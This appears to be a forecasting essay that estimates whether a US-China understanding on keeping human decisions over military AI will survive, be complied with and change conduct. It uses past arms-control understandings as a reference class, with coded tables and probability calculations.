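The compliance forecast depends heavily on which of Bessent's phrases is used. "Any military decisions" could cover defences that both countries already have. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator approving each shot. Whether using these guns breaks the understanding depends on whether their software counts as AI and whether switching them on counts as human involvement. The narrowest phrase gives a clearer criterion: "Neither military has launched a major operation without a human decision to launch it." The forecaster still has to define "major", perhaps as an attack on another state that kills at least 50 people.

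Even this version is hard to check, because outsiders can see that an attack took place but usually cannot see who or what decided to launch it. A published question would therefore have to resolve on credible public evidence of a violation rather than on the violation itself.

As AI systems become faster, the rule could also require less and less human judgment, even if both militaries obey it. If an officer must approve every target that a system recommends, and it makes 200 recommendations an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each and may do little more than press a button.

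A forecast of effectiveness needs a counterfactual criterion, such as "At least one of the two militaries required human approval in a situation where it would not have without the understanding." A panel of specialists, named in advance, would have to decide this from military directives, officials' testimony and any records that become public.

The main difficulty is that the pledge may restate existing policy. In a close precedent, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The United States had already committed in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keeping a human "in the loop". China had given no comparable public assurance, but it seems unlikely that its leaders had been planning to hand the decision to a machine. The statement may have usefully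 reassured each side about the other, but it probably did not change how either would decide.

Shenzhen covers more than nuclear weapons, so it has more room to have an effect. But a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An effect would be more likely if one government were about to relax its rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails to AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another ChinaTechNews.com article.

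### Recoding past understandings

The best reference class is informal understandings between rival powers about weapons or hostile conduct. No register lists them, so the eight cases here are well-known examples and not a complete count. Five demanded something costly:

- From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.
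- From 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union kept to most limits of the unratified SALT II treaty.
- In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each promised to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections.
- In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.
- Also in 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies.

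The other three were declarations that required little. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States agreed with Russia in 1994 and with China in 1998 not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could check where the other's missiles were aimed, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

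| Understanding | Abandoned within five years? | Kept until then? | Clear change in conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SALT II limits, 1979 | No | Mostly | No |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No | No, by US account | Disputed |
| Reagan–Gorbachev, 1985 | No | Too vague to judge | Disputed |
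| US–Russia targeting, 1994 | No | Unknown | No |
| US–China targeting, 1998 | No | Unknown | No |

Several of these codings are debatable. The hacking agreement is perhaps the hardest to code. It is also the most relevant, because it was an informal promise between the same two countries. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions after the agreement, but the decline had begun about a year earlier. American officials said in 2018 that China was breaking the promise, but neither government had formally abandoned it. The calculations below count the two disputed effects as "no".

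### Matching periods and units

Each coding covers five years from the date of the understanding, the same period as the Shenzhen question. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons belongs among the declarations that require little of the parties, but it is only two years old, so it cannot yet count toward a five-year rate.

The forecast covers the whole understanding, which ends if either side abandons it. If each party had a 0.1% chance of withdrawing per year, which is typical of multilateral treaties, there would be a 99% chance of both staying for five years. But that rate counts only legal withdrawals, while the Shenzhen criterion also counts public abandonment without a formal exit, such as Russia's suspension of New START. The 99% figure is therefore too high to use here unless the treaty data are recoded to include such cases.

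Compliance needs a different conversion, because the Shenzhen rule applies only when a military launches a major operation. Suppose the two militaries launch 15 such operations in five years, most of them American, and each has a 0.5% chance of going ahead without a human decision. The chance that none does is 0.995^15, or about 93%. The 0.5% is hard to estimate from past cases. Four of the five demanding promises were kept or mostly kept until someone abandoned them, but compliance with the undemanding declarations, which are more like Shenzhen, is unknown. The 93% therefore assumes that commanders want to keep launch decisions for themselves.

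### Averaging within each outcome

Three of the five costly promises lasted five years, as did all three low-cost declarations. Three of the costly promises clearly changed conduct, and none of the declarations did. Shenzhen looks more like a declaration, because it created no inspections and did not require either side to give up a weapon. A weight of 0.7 on the declarations and 0.3 on the costly promises gives:

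- survival: 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.88
- effectiveness: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18

The choice of weight pulls the two estimates in opposite directions:

| Weight on declarations | Survival | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 6% |

The less the Shenzhen pledge requires of its signatories, the more likely it is to last and the less likely it is to have an effect. A single forecast of "success" would hide this because it would combine two probabilities that move in opposite directions.

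Rates of 0% and 100% from three cases are too extreme to take literally. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class. The declarations' survival rate then falls from 3 out of 3 to 4 out of 5, and their effectiveness rate rises from 0 out of 3 to 1 out of 5. With the original weights, the pooled estimates become 73% for survival and 31% for effectiveness, a narrower but still large gap.

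### Linking the outcomes

Governments abandoned two of the eight understandings, and both had changed conduct. Of the six that lasted, only one clearly had. This could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a government constrained by an accord has something to gain by leaving it.

Only one of the five costly promises both lasted and worked, and none of the declarations did, so the weighted chance that Shenzhen does both is 0.3 × 0.20, or 6%. Multiplying the pooled rates for survival and effectiveness, which assumes the two outcomes are independent, gives 0.88 × 0.18, or 16%. Eight cases are too few to establish either figure, but they are a reason to doubt that assumption.

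Effectiveness can be estimated partly by comparing compliance with and without the understanding. If the chance of a violation is 7% with the understanding and 10% without it, the direct effect is to raise the chance of compliance by three percentage points, from 90% to 93%. Nearly all of the compliance would have happened anyway. The chance that the understanding has some effect is higher than 3%, because the criterion also covers smaller changes, such as a rule requiring human approval for drone strikes that fall short of a major operation.

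### Three estimates

| Outcome by 19 November 2031 | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government has abandoned or denied the understanding | 85% | 70–95% |
| Neither military has launched a major operation without a human decision | 93% | 75–98% |
| The understanding has changed at least one military's conduct | 10% | 3–40% |

The survival estimate lies between the raw and corrected rates, closer to the raw rate because silence counts as survival. The effectiveness estimate is below the 18% from past cases because both governments may already have been following the rule. The ranges are also judgments, reflecting different weights and codings, and are not statistical confidence intervals.

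The compliance figure is the estimated chance that no violation happens. If outsiders would detect only a fifth of violations and nobody made false accusations, a 7% chance of a violation would mean a 1.4% chance of public evidence of one. The forecast of compliance should therefore be nearly 99% for a question that resolves on public evidence. With the broader phrase "any military decisions", the chance of full compliance could easily be below half.

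The same steps would work for the incident channel, where the outcomes are easier to observe. Survival would mean that the line still operates. Compliance would mean that each side reports the incidents it promised to report, once the sides have defined those incidents. Effectiveness would mean that the channel prevented or shortened a crisis. Here too, a working line may not help. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

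### Too few cases to judge effectiveness

A sceptic could call the effectiveness estimate guesswork. It rests on only eight cases, which a forecaster picked from memorable episodes, and coding their effectiveness requires judging what governments would otherwise have done. Even if the eight were a random sample and every coding were right, three successes out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in six to two in three. The result also depends heavily on single cases. Some historians credit the 1985 declaration with helping to make the INF Treaty possible, and coding the declaration as effective would raise the pooled rate from 18% to 41%.

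Much of this objection is correct. The estimate cannot distinguish a 10% chance from a 15% chance, and nobody should use it to choose between two similar drafts of an accord. Forecasters will also find it hard to improve, because they learn from seeing their questions resolved, and a panel might never get the records it needs to resolve them.

Officials who rely on an accord have to assume something about whether it works, even if no one publishes an estimate of its effect. If the only published figure is an 85% chance of survival, many will use that. A rough estimate of the chance of an effect can be far off and still be much more accurate than the survival figure. Suppose the true chance of an effect is 10%. A forecast of 40%, at the top of the range, would add 0.09 to the expected Brier score, while a forecast of 85% would add 0.56.

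The whole range lies below 50%, so a government that would rely on the understanding only if it probably worked should not rely on it yet. A forecaster who thinks the range is too narrow can widen it, and readers who disagree with the forecast can check the published codings to see which case they dispute. Having several people code the cases independently would show how much the range depends on one person's judgment.

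More cases would help, but evidence about Shenzhen itself may arrive sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, and the two sides have said they will draw up an action plan for their relationship. A written definition of human involvement would make the understanding easier to assess. A new Chinese military rule requiring human approval would be stronger evidence of an effect, as would a decision by American officials to drop a plan to relax their own rule, if they cited the understanding as the reason. Forecasters could ask whether either event will happen by the end of 2027. The answers would cover implementation and early conduct and would not settle effectiveness, but they would be known within about a year and give forecasters a reason to raise or lower the 10%.
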